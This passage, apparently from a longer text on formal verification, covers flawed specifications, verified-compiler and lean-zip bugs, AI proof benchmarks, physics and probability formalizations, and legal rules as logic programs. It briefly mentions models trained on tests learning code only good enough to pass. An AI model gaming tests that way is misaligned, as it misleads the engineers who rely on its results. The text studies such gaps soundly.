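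A proof about a program relies on a specification, which defines the acceptable outputs for each input, and a semantics, which describes what the code does when it runs. The proof shows that any output the code produces under the semantics is acceptable under the specification. If either description is wrong, the program can be faulty even though the proof is valid.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

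Suppose the engineer asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order:

```
def Ordered (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

def emptySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem emptySort_ok : Ordered emptySort :=
  fun xs => List.Pairwise.nil
```

The specification, Ordered, requires that no number in the output is larger than a number after it. The function emptySort ignores its input and always returns the empty list, []. The empty list satisfies Ordered because it has no numbers in the wrong order, so Lean accepts the proof even though the function discards the engineer's data.

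The same omission can weaken a test. *The Specification Spectrum* recommends property-based testing, in which a program generates random inputs and checks some property of each output. Its sorting example checks only that the output is in order, so emptySort would always pass.

*Week 9*, a chapter of an online Lean course, gives a specification that rules this out. With shorter names, it reads:

```
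def CorrectSort (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
```

The new condition, Perm, requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with the same number of copies of each element. The empty list isn't a rearrangement of [3, 1], so emptySort fails. Perm alone would not be enough, because a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. Together the two conditions allow exactly one output for each input, because a given collection of numbers has only one ascending order.

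The course proves that insertion sort meets this specification. The algorithm sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and inserts the first number where it belongs. The proof shows that inserting a number into an ordered list keeps the list ordered and changes its contents only by adding that number. Induction then covers lists of every length, because the empty list is ordered and each longer list needs only one more insertion.

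Even the repaired specification doesn't limit how long the function takes. A function that tries every arrangement of the list until it finds an ordered one would also satisfy it, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter that uses the same two conditions, discusses how much time and memory sorting needs but explicitly leaves this unproved.

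Sorting is unusually easy to specify. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete specification of a real application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. So engineers often prove something narrower, for example that a program never accesses memory it shouldn't.

### What the code does when it runs

Lean is also a programming language, so its kernel can directly compute with a function like insertion sort. For a program in another language, someone first has to describe formally what each instruction does, and that description has to match how the language actually behaves.

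Binary search finds an item in an ordered list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the item, and repeating. Java's standard library used to calculate the middle of positions lo and hi as (lo + hi) / 2. This formula is right for ordinary whole numbers, but in Java's standard integers a sum above 2,147,483,647 wraps round to a negative number. If lo is 1.5 billion and hi is 2 billion, their sum becomes −794,967,296, so the calculated middle is negative and can't be a position in the list.

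According to Amrollahi and colleagues, this error survived for nearly a decade because no test used a large enough list. They cite it as a bug that a specification would catch, which is true only if the semantics includes the wrapping. Someone who modelled Java's integers as Lean's natural numbers, which have no upper limit, could have proved the faulty code correct.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, used proof-carrying code, the forerunner of today's proof certificates, to let an operating system run strangers' code inside its own protected memory. Code runs faster there, but one bad instruction could corrupt the whole system. The scheme works as follows:

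1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, which sets out what the code may do and what it can take for granted when it starts.
2. The supplier works through the program's instructions to find the condition under which they all obey the policy, proves that this condition holds, and sends the program with the proof.
3. The recipient derives the condition again from the program that arrived, and checks that the proof establishes it.
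4. If it does, the recipient runs the program as often as it likes with no further checks.

Necula and Lee give the example of an operating system that keeps a table with an entry for each user. An entry has a tag and, 8 bytes later, some data. A user's code may read both parts of its own entry, but may change the data only if the tag isn't 0. Suppose the code reads the tag, stops if it is 0, and otherwise changes the data. If the entry is at address r, the condition for safety is:

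```
readable(r) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 → writable(r + 8))
```

This follows immediately from the policy. If someone removes the instruction that tests the tag, the second part becomes writable(r + 8) with no condition attached. The policy doesn't guarantee that, so the old proof no longer applies and nobody can construct a new one. Tampering can escape detection only if the altered program is still safe.

Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. They generated the proofs automatically, and checking one took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters ran faster than those made safe by other methods, most of which check the code's behaviour as it runs. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) extended the approach to assembly code that programs in the language ML could call. As with Lean's kernel, the recipient needs to trust only a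 simple checking algorithm, and the policy.

A filter that discarded every message would also satisfy a policy about memory. But the recipient writes the policy before seeing the code, so the supplier can't weaken it, just as a prover can't change a theorem that someone else has already stated.

### Where verified systems still fail

Extensive testing of verified software has shown where its faults tend to be. An early subject was CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into processor instructions) with a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of C programs. In 2011 researchers tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and looked for programs that gave different results depending on which compiler translated them.

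The researchers reported 325 bugs across the 11 compilers. In the compilers other than CompCert, many of the bugs were in the stages that rearrange code to make it faster. CompCert had proofs for these stages, and the researchers found no such bugs in them after about six years of processor time. But they found six errors that produced wrong code in CompCert's front end, which prepares the source code for the verified stages and had no proof. One error affected the comparison −1 <= (1 && x), which should always be true because the expression in brackets is always 0 or 1. CompCert's compiled code evaluated it as false.

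Two more bugs came from CompCert's semantics for the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that the processor doesn't have, but the next tool rejected it. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to cover more of the compiler.

Testing improved the unverified compilers as well. One of the researchers later ran a million random programs through newer versions of CompCert and two leading unverified compilers and found no errors in any of them. Such tests could no longer distinguish the verified compiler from the unverified ones, though they covered only the kinds of programs that Csmith generates.

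*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified research prototypes in which several computers keep copies of the same data. The computers have to agree even when messages go missing or a machine crashes, and the rules for this, called protocols, are notoriously hard to get right. Over more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols, which the proofs covered. Unverified systems of this kind, including mature ones, have many protocol bugs.

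Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. One server was written to read a client's whole request in a single network call, and it crashed when the call returned only part of the request. The same system let a client hide a second command in a request by putting a line break in an item's name. After one such request, asking for key1 returned the value stored under key2. The proof covered a server that receives the requests its clients send, but the shim layer was delivering different ones.

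Another three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could let incorrect programs pass verification. The last two bugs were in specifications. One specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once, so if the request were a payment, a duplicated message could charge a customer twice.

The components with the bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code, so Fonseca and colleagues could build a testing toolkit that focused on them, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The three systems are old and were never meant for commercial use, so their bug count is a poor guide to verified software today. The location of the bugs is more informative, because a system built by AI agents in 2026 had the same weakness.

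### lean-zip

The system was lean-zip, a library for compressing files. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), Kim Morrison, one of Lean's core developers, built it with the AI agent Claude Code in about 660 sessions between February and April 2026. With shorter names, one of its main theorems is:

```
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
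    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

One theorem about lean-zip is that decompressing its compressed data gives back the original, for any data smaller than a gigabyte and at any compression level. But like the first sorting specification, the theorem doesn't fully specify the program. It would also hold for a pair of functions that left the data unchanged and saved no space, so users also depend on lean-zip's other proofs about the compression method. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, not the malformed files an attacker would send.

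*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation, because Claude might give up if it learned that the code was verified, and then had Claude search for bugs. In about 19 hours, 16 programs ran the code almost 106 million times on strange inputs. They found no memory faults in the compiled Lean code but two bugs elsewhere.

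Nobody had proved any theorems about lean-zip's archive parser, which opens ZIP files, and the post compares the parser to CompCert's unverified front end. A ZIP file records how much data it contains, and the parser requested that much memory without checking the recorded size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program. The standard unzip program first compares the recorded size with the file's real size.

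The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory and files for compiled Lean programs. When a program requested n bytes, the runtime added 24 for its own records. If n was the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped round to 23. The runtime then set aside 23 bytes and could read far more data into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and was the same kind of mistake as the one in Java's binary search.

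Neither bug makes the theorem false, and neither was a flaw in the kernel. A user's program can still crash, though, because it runs the parser and the runtime along with the verified code. The proofs also aren't the only reason for the good result for the Lean code. Lean itself prevents many of the memory faults common in C, and even the unverified parser had none of its own.

### How well AI models prove their own code correct

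Verina and VeriBench are collections of small programming tasks in Lean, each with a formal specification and a set of tests. Amrollahi and colleagues used them to compare how often models pass tests with how often they can prove their code correct. A model received the specification and wrote a program. If the program passed the tests, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove that it met the specification, and then up to 50 to prove that it didn't, by finding an input on which it failed. The results were:

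| Benchmark and model | Tasks | Passed the tests | Passed and proved correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina, Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 142 | 29 |
| Verina, GPT-5.1 | 189 | 136 | 35 |
| VeriBench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 153 | 60 | 1 |
| VeriBench, GPT-5.1 | 153 | 44 | 1 |

On Verina, the models could prove correct a fifth to a quarter of the programs that passed the tests, and on VeriBench almost none. They proved none of these programs incorrect. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the unproved programs are probably correct, so the gap measures how often an engineer would receive code that is proved neither correct nor incorrect, rather than how many bugs the tests missed.

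In a smaller trial on 20 Verina tasks, models had to prove the benchmark's own reference programs correct. Each program has a known proof, so bugs can't explain the failures. The newest Claude model passed all the tests when it wrote its own code, but the proof rate stayed in single digits.

These figures probably understate what models can do now. Both models in the main experiment are several generations old, and each call was limited to 4,096 tokens, which leaves little room for a long proof. Agents with far larger budgets built lean-zip that spring, and others formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in August. The benchmarks show that these models found proving a program correct much harder than writing it, but they don't measure how often a current system would succeed if it could work for days.

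Amrollahi and colleagues conclude that coding benchmarks should require proofs, partly because models trained to pass tests may learn to write code that is only good enough to pass. Better tests can catch more errors. When researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a popular benchmark, about a third of the solutions that had passed now failed, which shows how misleading the earlier scores were. But even a larger set of tests leaves some inputs untried.

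To show that specifications can also catch bugs in ordinary software, the paper formalizes six errors that the tests of widely used Python libraries had missed. One was in code for generating derangements, which are rearrangements of a list that leave no item in its original place. The code compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. Given the list [1, 0], it therefore accepted [1, 0], in which nothing has moved. The Lean specification requires every accepted candidate to differ from the original list in every position, so the faulty code fails and the repaired code passes.

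The specifications were short, with a median of 28 lines. But the researchers wrote them after reading the bug reports, when they knew what to rule out, and chose the six clearest of about 20 attempts. Thinking of the right property in advance is much harder. The derangement specification is also deliberately incomplete, so code that rejected every candidate would satisfy it.

To catch gaps like this, Amrollahi and colleagues want human experts to review every specification when they build a benchmark. They consider flaws in the proof checker a much smaller risk because they have been rare, although the Lean kernel flaws of summer 2026 weaken that argument.

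### Whether a proof can cover a physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more basic objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm with certainty because it is an abstract object, but that a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show how it behaves. He concluded that no proof can guarantee what a computer will do.

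Fetzer is right that the guarantee is conditional. Necula and Lee proved their packet filters safe on an abstract machine, a simplified mathematical description of the DEC Alpha processor. It leaves out the processor's cache, timing and interrupts. If a real chip adds two numbers incorrectly, the theorem is still true of the abstract machine, but the filter may not be safe on that chip.

Advocates of verification usually argue that a proof shows exactly which assumptions remain. Fonseca and colleagues list them for the three systems they studied: the specification, the verifier, the compiler and other build tools, the libraries, the operating system and the hardware. If the verified program misbehaves, at least one item on the list must be at fault. Without a proof, the fault could also be in the program's logic. Engineers can use the list to decide what to test, and they can remove an assumption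 by proving it, as CompCert's developer did with part of the front end.

This reply answers Fetzer only in part, because listing an assumption does not show how it could fail. Anyone relying on lean-zip could have known that they were trusting Lean's runtime, but this would not have told them that adding 24 to a very large number could produce 23. Some assumptions are so basic that nobody questions them until they fail. For example, semantics for programs normally assume that memory keeps its contents until an instruction changes them. In the Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same row of a memory chip so often and so quickly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. No proof about the program's instructions could have revealed this, because it results from how the chip stores electric charge.

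## Proofs in physics, engineering and probability

Physicists and engineers deliberately make assumptions about the physical world. They write a model, a set of equations that describes part of the world, and derive conclusions from it. As with the shingling theorem, Lean can check that the conclusions follow from the equations, but only measurement can show how well the equations fit the world.

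Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, illustrate this with kinetic energy. They describe a particle in Lean by a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive, define its kinetic energy as ½mv², and prove that this is never negative. The formula works well for a car, but a particle at 90% of the speed of light has about three times as much kinetic energy as the formula gives. The theorem still holds at that speed, so an overseer couldn't tell from the proof that the formula is inaccurate there.

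### Physics in Lean

The largest physics library in Lean is Physlib, which was called PhysLean until it merged with a library on quantum information. It covers parts of electromagnetism, classical and quantum mechanics, quantum field theory and string theory. Yanahama and Sannai tried their tool for finding relevant definitions on five Physlib theorems. To be sure what each theorem means, a reader would have to check between 11 and 94 of the library's declarations.

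Physlib's contributors choose a starting point, as physicists do when they write papers, and derive what follows. Someone else can later derive that starting point from a more fundamental theory. The contributors can therefore work without a single set of axioms for physics, which mathematicians have wanted since David Hilbert asked for one in 1900. *HepLean* (2024), which describes an early version of Physlib, explains that the library stores a calculation as a theorem, with the result as the statement and the working as the proof.

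An author can enter a physical law in Lean either as a hypothesis of a theorem or as an axiom. Krippendorf and colleagues discourage axioms, because people may add incompatible ones. If one contributor declares as an axiom that the strength of gravity is 9.8 and another that it is 9.81, anyone who imports both can prove that 9.8 equals 9.81, and therefore anything else. Making the two values hypotheses of separate theorems avoids this contradiction, because each theorem applies only where gravity has the value it assumes.

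### From assumptions to a result in chemistry

In 1918 Irving Langmuir published a model of adsorption, the process by which gas molecules stick to a solid surface. The model predicts what fraction of the adsorption sites on a surface will hold a molecule at a given pressure. *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues, 2022) translates Langmuir's derivation into Lean.

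Let P be the pressure, S the concentration of empty sites and A the concentration of occupied ones. Molecules land on the surface at the rate k_ad·P·S and leave it at the rate k_d·A, where k_ad and k_d are constants. At equilibrium the two rates are equal:

```
k_ad·P·S = k_d·A
```

Dividing by k_d, and writing K for k_ad/k_d, gives A = K·P·S. The occupied fraction is A/(S + A), which is K·P·S/(S + K·P·S). Cancelling S gives Langmuir's formula:

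```
occupied fraction = K·P / (1 + K·P)
```

If K is 0.5 per bar and the pressure is 2 bar, half the sites are occupied. One of the paper's Lean versions, in current notation, reads:

```
theorem langmuir (P k_ad k_d A S : ℝ)
    (hreaction : k_ad * P * S = k_d * A)
    (hS : S ≠ 0) (hk_d : k_d ≠ 0) :
    A / (S + A) = k_ad / k_d * P / (1 + k_ad / k_d * P)
```

The hypotheses hS and hk_d are needed because the derivation divides by S and k_d. Chemists rarely write down such conditions, and they also make mistakes that Lean would catch. The paper Bobbin and colleagues first submitted had the wrong symbol in one equation of the handwritten derivation. Neither they nor the referees noticed the mistake, and a reader found it online.

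Langmuir also assumed that all sites are alike. In the theorem, this assumption is only implicit in hreaction, which uses one pair of constants for the whole surface. Suppose that half the sites on a real surface hold molecules tightly, with K = 9, and half loosely, with K = 1/9. At a pressure of 1, 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second are occupied, so half the surface is full and a chemist would conclude that K = 1. With that value, the formula predicts that 90% of the sites will be full at a pressure of 9, but the actual figure is 74%. The theorem is still true, but hreaction does not hold with the constants the chemist measured.

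### Mistakes in published derivations

Langmuir's model allows only one layer of molecules. In 1938 Stephen Brunauer, Paul Emmett and Edward Teller extended it to any number of layers in BET theory. According to their formula, the amount of adsorbed gas becomes infinite at the pressure 1/C_L. They argued that the amount must also become infinite at the saturation pressure, where the gas condenses into a liquid, so the two pressures must be the same.

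Bobbin and colleagues couldn't reproduce this argument in Lean. Mathlib lacked some of the mathematics at the time, and they also noticed that the argument works only if a constant C, which compares the first layer with the others, is at least 1. If C is ½, for example, the formula also becomes infinite at 2/C_L, and the argument doesn't show which of the two pressures is the saturation pressure. So they made the equality an explicit assumption of their theorem.

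Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, found an outright error. The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs field, and a popular extension has two. The potential energy of the two fields needs a lower limit, because otherwise the fields could keep falling to lower energies forever. A widely cited paper from 2006 gave a test for whether such a limit exists. Tooby-Smith's counterexample passes the test but has no lower limit. In simplified notation, its potential is:

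```
V = y + (r − x)²
```

Here r, x and y are quantities calculated from the two fields. They can take any values as long as r isn't negative and x² + y² is at most r².

The 2006 test checks one direction at a time, fixing the ratios x/r and y/r and letting r grow. V has a lower limit in each direction, because the squared term eventually outweighs y if x is less than r, and y has to be 0 if x equals r. But no single lower limit holds for all directions. If y = −100, x = 1,000,000 and r is just large enough to be allowed, then r − x is about 0.005, its square is negligible, and V is almost exactly −100. Making y more negative and x large enough lowers V without limit.

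Tooby-Smith doesn't expect the error to affect many later results, because it matters only for potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable. He is more concerned about what it implies for other papers. One paper is far too small a sample to estimate how common such errors are, but this was one of the first physics research papers anyone had tried to formalize, and he chose it because he expected it to be easy and correct.

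In quantum information theory, people had found a gap in the proof of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma before anyone formalized it in Lean. According to Krippendorf and colleagues, checking the corrected proof in Lean revealed some further minor imprecisions.

### Learning how a machine behaves

Engineers often have to work out a model's constants from measurements. System identification is the study of how to build a model of a machine or process from a record of its inputs and outputs. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, introduce Lean to this field with a very simple system, in which the output y₁ is the input φ₁ multiplied by an unknown constant θ:

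```
theorem estimator_exact (θ φ₁ y₁ : ℝ)
    (hdata : y₁ = φ₁ * θ) (hφ : φ₁ ≠ 0) :
    y₁ / φ₁ = θ
```

The input might be the voltage applied to a motor and the output its speed. If the voltage is 2 and the speed is 6, the constant is 3. The condition that φ₁ isn't 0 is needed because a motor with no voltage stands still whatever its constant is. Mejari and colleagues also prove the converse, that an engineer can't determine θ when φ₁ is 0.

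The other hypothesis, hdata, requires a perfect measurement. If the sensor reads 6.2 instead of 6, the engineer calculates a constant of 3.1, which is wrong. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because hdata is false for that reading.

A small error of this kind can undermine a proof of safety. Another theorem in the paper concerns a system whose state is multiplied by a constant a at each step. If a is between −1 and 1, a state that starts in an interval centred on 0 never leaves it. Suppose an engineer measures a as 1.00 when it is really 1.01. The state then grows by 1% per step and doubles in about 70 steps, even though Lean has correctly checked the proof that it stays within its limits.

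The paper's main example is a lemma from Lennart Ljung's standard textbook on system identification. Random noise e often reaches the output of a system in altered form. For example, each disturbance v might be the current noise minus half the previous noise:

```
v(t) = e(t) − ½·e(t−1)
```

The lemma gives conditions under which an engineer can recover the noise from the disturbances. Here the formula is:

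```
e(t) = v(t) + ½·v(t−1) + ¼·v(t−2) + …
```

Ljung's proof changes the order of an infinite double sum, which is valid only under certain conditions. Lean requires a justification for this step, and when Mejari and colleagues looked for one, they found a case in which the step fails. If the noise has always halved at each step (…, 8, 4, 2, 1, ½), then each value minus half the previous one is 0, every disturbance is 0, and the formula gives 0 instead of e(t).

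This sequence grows without limit further into the past, so nobody would call it noise. If the noise is random with a finite variance, as Ljung assumes, the formula works with probability one. The lemma is therefore true "almost surely", although its wording may suggest that it holds for every possible sequence. The Lean version makes the "almost surely" explicit and assumes that the average size of the noise has an upper limit. If the noise itself has an upper limit, the formula works for every sequence. An engineer with a finite record of real data would never notice the difference, but someone who cited the lemma in a longer proof might need to know about it.

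Mejari and colleagues wrote the Lean code with the help of Claude Code and checked the statements themselves. They mention earlier work in other proof assistants, including a Rocq proof about a controller that swings a pendulum upright. They also mention several new Lean libraries on control. *Towards a Formalised Framework for Analog Electronics and Circuit Theory* (2026) applies the approach to electrical circuits.

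### Hoeffding's inequality

Theorems of probability can bound the uncertainty in a measurement. Suppose a model judges from photographs whether welds are cracked. An overseer picks 1,000 welds at random, has an expert check the model's verdicts, and finds that 30 are wrong. She estimates the error rate at 3% and wants to know how far that could be from the true rate.

Wassily Hoeffding published an answer in 1963. If the n trials are independent, p is the true rate and p̂ is the estimate, then:

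```
P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)
```

The proof has five steps:

1. Let Xᵢ be 1 if verdict i is wrong and 0 if it is right. The estimate is too high by at least ε when the sum of all the differences Xᵢ − p is at least nε. For any positive number s, this happens exactly when exp(s × the sum) is at least exp(snε). A positive quantity with average m reaches a level L with probability at most m/L, so the probability is at most the average of exp(s × the sum) divided by exp(snε).
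2. The exponential of a sum is a product, with one factor for each trial. Because the trials are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages.
3. Each Xᵢ is between 0 and 1, and it follows that each factor has an average of at most exp(s²/8).
4. The probability is therefore at most exp(ns²/8 − snε). This is smallest when s = 4ε, which gives exp(−2nε²).
5. The same argument covers estimates that are too low. Adding the two probabilities gives the factor of 2.

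For 95% confidence, the overseer sets the right-hand side to 0.05. With n = 1,000, this gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 0.043. She can conclude that the true error rate is at most 7.3%, using a method that fails in no more than 5% of cases.

The 95% means that if she used the method to test 100 different models, she should expect no more than about five of the true rates to fall outside the limits. It isn't the probability that any particular verdict is right. Suppose that 1 weld in 100 is cracked and that the model is wrong 3% of the time on cracked and sound welds alike. Among 10,000 welds, it will correctly report 97 of the 100 cracked ones, but it will also wrongly report 297 of the 9,900 sound ones as cracked. So although 97% of its verdicts are right, a weld it reports as cracked has only about a 25% chance of being cracked.

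Lean can also check this calculation, which uses Bayes' theorem, but the overseer has to supply the figure of 1 in 100 and the assumption that the error rate is the same for both kinds of weld. Her test is poor evidence for that assumption, because a random sample of 1,000 welds contains only about ten cracked ones. For ten trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of up to 43 percentage points.

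### When conditions drift

Now suppose the factory starts using a new steel whose welds look different, and the model gets 30% of them wrong. Once the new steel makes up half of production, the model's overall error rate is 16.5%, more than twice the overseer's upper limit. Hoeffding's inequality is still true, and the calculation for the original 1,000 welds is still correct, but those welds were a random sample of the old production, so the theorem doesn't apply to what the factory makes now.

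The change may also happen during the test. The inequality still holds if the error rate varies from one trial to the next, but it then limits the error in the estimate of the average rate. If the rate rose steadily from 1% to 5%, the overseer would correctly estimate an average of about 3%, but by the end of the test the model would be making errors 5% of the time.

Step 2 fails if the trials aren't independent. For example, the 1,000 photographs might show only 100 welds, each photographed ten times. If the model gives the same verdict on all ten photographs of a weld, the overseer effectively has 100 trials, and the possible error rises from 4.3 to 13.6 percentage points. Lean would still accept the smaller figure if the theorem assumed independence, because Lean has no access to the photographs.

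The overseer can detect drift by repeating the test. Suppose a second sample of 1,000 welds gives an error rate of 16.5%, so that the two estimates differ by 13.5 points. If the true rate hadn't changed, at least one estimate would be off by 6.75 points or more, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of this is less than 1 in 2,000. She therefore has good reason to reject the assumption that the rate stayed the same.

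### Probability and learning theory in Lean

Mathlib includes Hoeffding's inequality and much of basic probability theory, such as independence, conditional averages and the strong law of large numbers. These results were enough for Mejari and colleagues to prove that the noise formula works with probability one. The separate project on Brownian motion, described earlier, extends this to quantities that vary randomly over time. In Isabelle, people have verified the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by averaging many random samples. Krippendorf and colleagues point out that such a proof limits the chance of an error but doesn't make any single estimate exact.

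Statistical learning theory studies how well a model will do on new data when someone chose it for doing well on old data. The simplest result follows from Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose the overseer tests M models on the same 1,000 welds and picks the best. An unusually low error rate may now be a matter of luck, so she needs all M estimates to be accurate at once. The chance that at least one is wrong by ε or more is at most the sum of the separate chances:

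```
P(some estimate is off by ε or more) ≤ 2M·exp(−2nε²)
```

At 95% confidence, the possible error rises from 4.3 points for one model to 5.8 points for 20 models and 9.4 points for a million. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of M, the number of models. Training a neural network amounts to choosing from an infinite family of models, so learning theory replaces M with a measure of how flexible the family is.

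Zhang and colleagues list statistical learning theory and the theory of reinforcement learning among the subjects of large Lean projects. The theorems in these subjects usually assume that new data come from the same source as the old, so they would not apply to the new steel either.

Some guarantees apply to a single trained network and don't rely on sampling. Physicists train neural networks to approximate the solutions of differential equations, and a method called ∂-CROWN can certify how closely a network satisfies its equation at every point of a region. Bounding the network's distance from the true solution requires further assumptions about the equation and its boundary conditions.

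### Explicit assumptions and unearned authority

In most of these examples, the conclusion was already familiar, and the formal version listed the conditions for it more clearly. Krippendorf and colleagues consider this a major benefit for physics, where people often use approximations without writing down when they are valid. For example, a textbook on pendulums may replace sin x with x "for small angles". A Lean theorem would have to be specific, perhaps stating that the error is at most 0.00017 when x is between −0.1 and 0.1. A reader could then see that the theorem doesn't cover x = 1, where the error is about 0.16.

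The objection is that many people will see that Lean has verified a result and never look at the assumptions. When one of Bobbin's co-authors described their proof of the BET formula to an experimentalist, the experimentalist replied, "but BET isn't accurate." The theory is a rough approximation for many materials, and proving the formula doesn't make it more accurate. *LeanBET* (2026) describes a program, with theorems about its main steps, that uses the theory to estimate a material's surface area. The program agreed with an established one to within machine precision in 18 of 19 cases. This is good evidence that it does the calculation correctly, but someone could wrongly conclude that the surface areas are equally precise.

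Krippendorf and colleagues share some of this concern, although Sarra works for a company that develops formalization tools and Tooby-Smith is a maintainer of Physlib. They write that code which compiles makes people overconfident, and that in a subject like history a formal proof could be a "false certificate of value", because historical events have too many causes to model. They also warn about theorems whose names promise more than the proofs deliver. A simple case would be:

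```
def force (m a : ℝ) : ℝ := m * a

theorem newtons_second_law (m a : ℝ) :
    force m a = m * a := rfl
```

The author has only defined force as mass times acceleration and then repeated the definition, but a reader who saw just the theorem's name might think that Lean had confirmed a law of physics.

Authors can reduce the risk by publishing the evidence for each assumption next to the theorem. This won't reveal an assumption that is implicit in an equation, such as Langmuir's assumption that all sites are identical, and providing the evidence is much harder for a model of the whole world, which some proposals for provably safe AI require. It would be easy for the weld inspector. The certificate could give the date of the test and the type of steel, so the overseer might notice that the factory had changed its steel, which she couldn't learn by rechecking the proof.

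## Proofs about law, written rules and ordinary-language answers

Legislators decide what should follow from the facts, whereas a model in physics describes how the world behaves. In principle, someone can therefore translate legal rules into logic and derive the result in any case. The method works best for subjects such as tax, pensions and citizenship, where much of the law consists of definitions and calculations.

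### A statute as a program

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated most of a 1981 law on citizenship into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Fariba Sadri, then a student, did the translation in two months without legal help. The act's first section makes a person born in the United Kingdom a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent is a citizen or is settled there. In standard Prolog notation, the part about citizen parents looks roughly like this:

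```
citizen(X) :-
    born_in_uk(X), birth_date(X, D), act_in_force(D),
    parent(Z, X), citizen_on(Z, D).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program searches for a rule with that conclusion and tries to establish each of the rule's conditions. It prompts the user for any missing facts, such as where Peter was born. The user can ask how the program reached its answer and see the rules and facts from which it follows.

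The translation took much trial and error. At first it treated parenthood as permanent. But under the act a man was the father only of his legitimate children, and a child could become legitimate if the parents married later, so every rule about parents needed a date. Sergot and colleagues compare the translated rules to axioms in mathematics, and point out that neither can be rigorously justified.

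### Rules that later facts can defeat

Suppose a benefits office has two rules. A child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with a parent, and a child who works full time does not qualify. Charlie is 18, lives with his father Bob and works full time. Anyone reading the rules would treat the second as an exception to the first. But if someone copies them into Lean as two separate assumptions, they contradict each other:

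```
example (Child : Type)
    (Under21 AtHome Works Qualifies : Child → Prop)
    (r1 : ∀ x, Under21 x → AtHome x → Qualifies x)
    (r2 : ∀ x, Works x → ¬ Qualifies x)
    (charlie : Child) (h1 : Under21 charlie)
    (h2 : AtHome charlie) (h3 : Works charlie) : 2 = 5 :=
  absurd (r1 charlie h1 h2) (r2 charlie h3)
```

Adding "and does not work full time" to the first rule removes the contradiction, but then nobody can prove that a child qualifies without first proving that the child has no full-time job. Officials often assume instead that an exception doesn't apply until they see evidence that it does, and they change the decision if that evidence turns up later.

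Ordinary logic has no direct way to represent this, because a new fact never invalidates an old proof. If a conclusion follows from ten facts, it also follows from those ten and an eleventh. Legal conclusions are often defeasible, which means that new facts can defeat them. One way to deal with this in Lean is to prove theorems about the office's file on Charlie instead of about Charlie himself:

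```
structure CaseFile where
  age : Nat
  atHome : Bool
  shownToWork : Bool

def qualifies (f : CaseFile) : Bool :=
  f.age < 21 && f.atHome && !f.shownToWork

example : qualifies ⟨18, true, false⟩ = true := rfl
example : qualifies ⟨18, true, true⟩ = false := rfl
```

The first theorem is about a file with no evidence of full-time work, and the second is about the same file after a payslip arrives. Both theorems are true, but an overseer who still relied on the first would pay a benefit to someone who isn't entitled to it. She therefore needs to know which version of the file a proof is about.

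Prolog has a built-in rule of this kind, called negation as failure, which treats a claim as false if every attempt to prove it fails. This is reasonable only when the program has all the relevant rules and facts. Sergot and colleagues, who used it for most of the act's exceptions, note that finding every legal provision that might matter is notoriously difficult.

Their translation also exposed a gap in the act. A newborn baby found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as having a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. If the parents are later identified and neither was a citizen or settled, the program has to withdraw its conclusion that the baby is a citizen, which the act made no provision for.

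Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, describe a programming language designed around exceptions. A lawyer and a programmer go through a statute together and write the code for each paragraph directly below its text. One of their examples is an American tax rule about selling a home. People who have owned and lived in their home for at least two of the last five years pay no tax on the first $250,000 of profit, and for many married couples the limit is $500,000. With shorter names, the limit looks like this in Catala:

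```
definition cap equals $250,000

exception definition cap
  under condition qualifying_couple
  consequence equals $500,000
```

If one exception applies, Catala uses its value, and if none applies, it uses the general rule. If two apply and neither has priority, the program stops with an error. It would also stop if the author left out the word "exception", because a qualifying couple would then have two limits. Catala therefore reports the same kind of conflict that let Lean prove 2 = 5, and someone has to resolve it.

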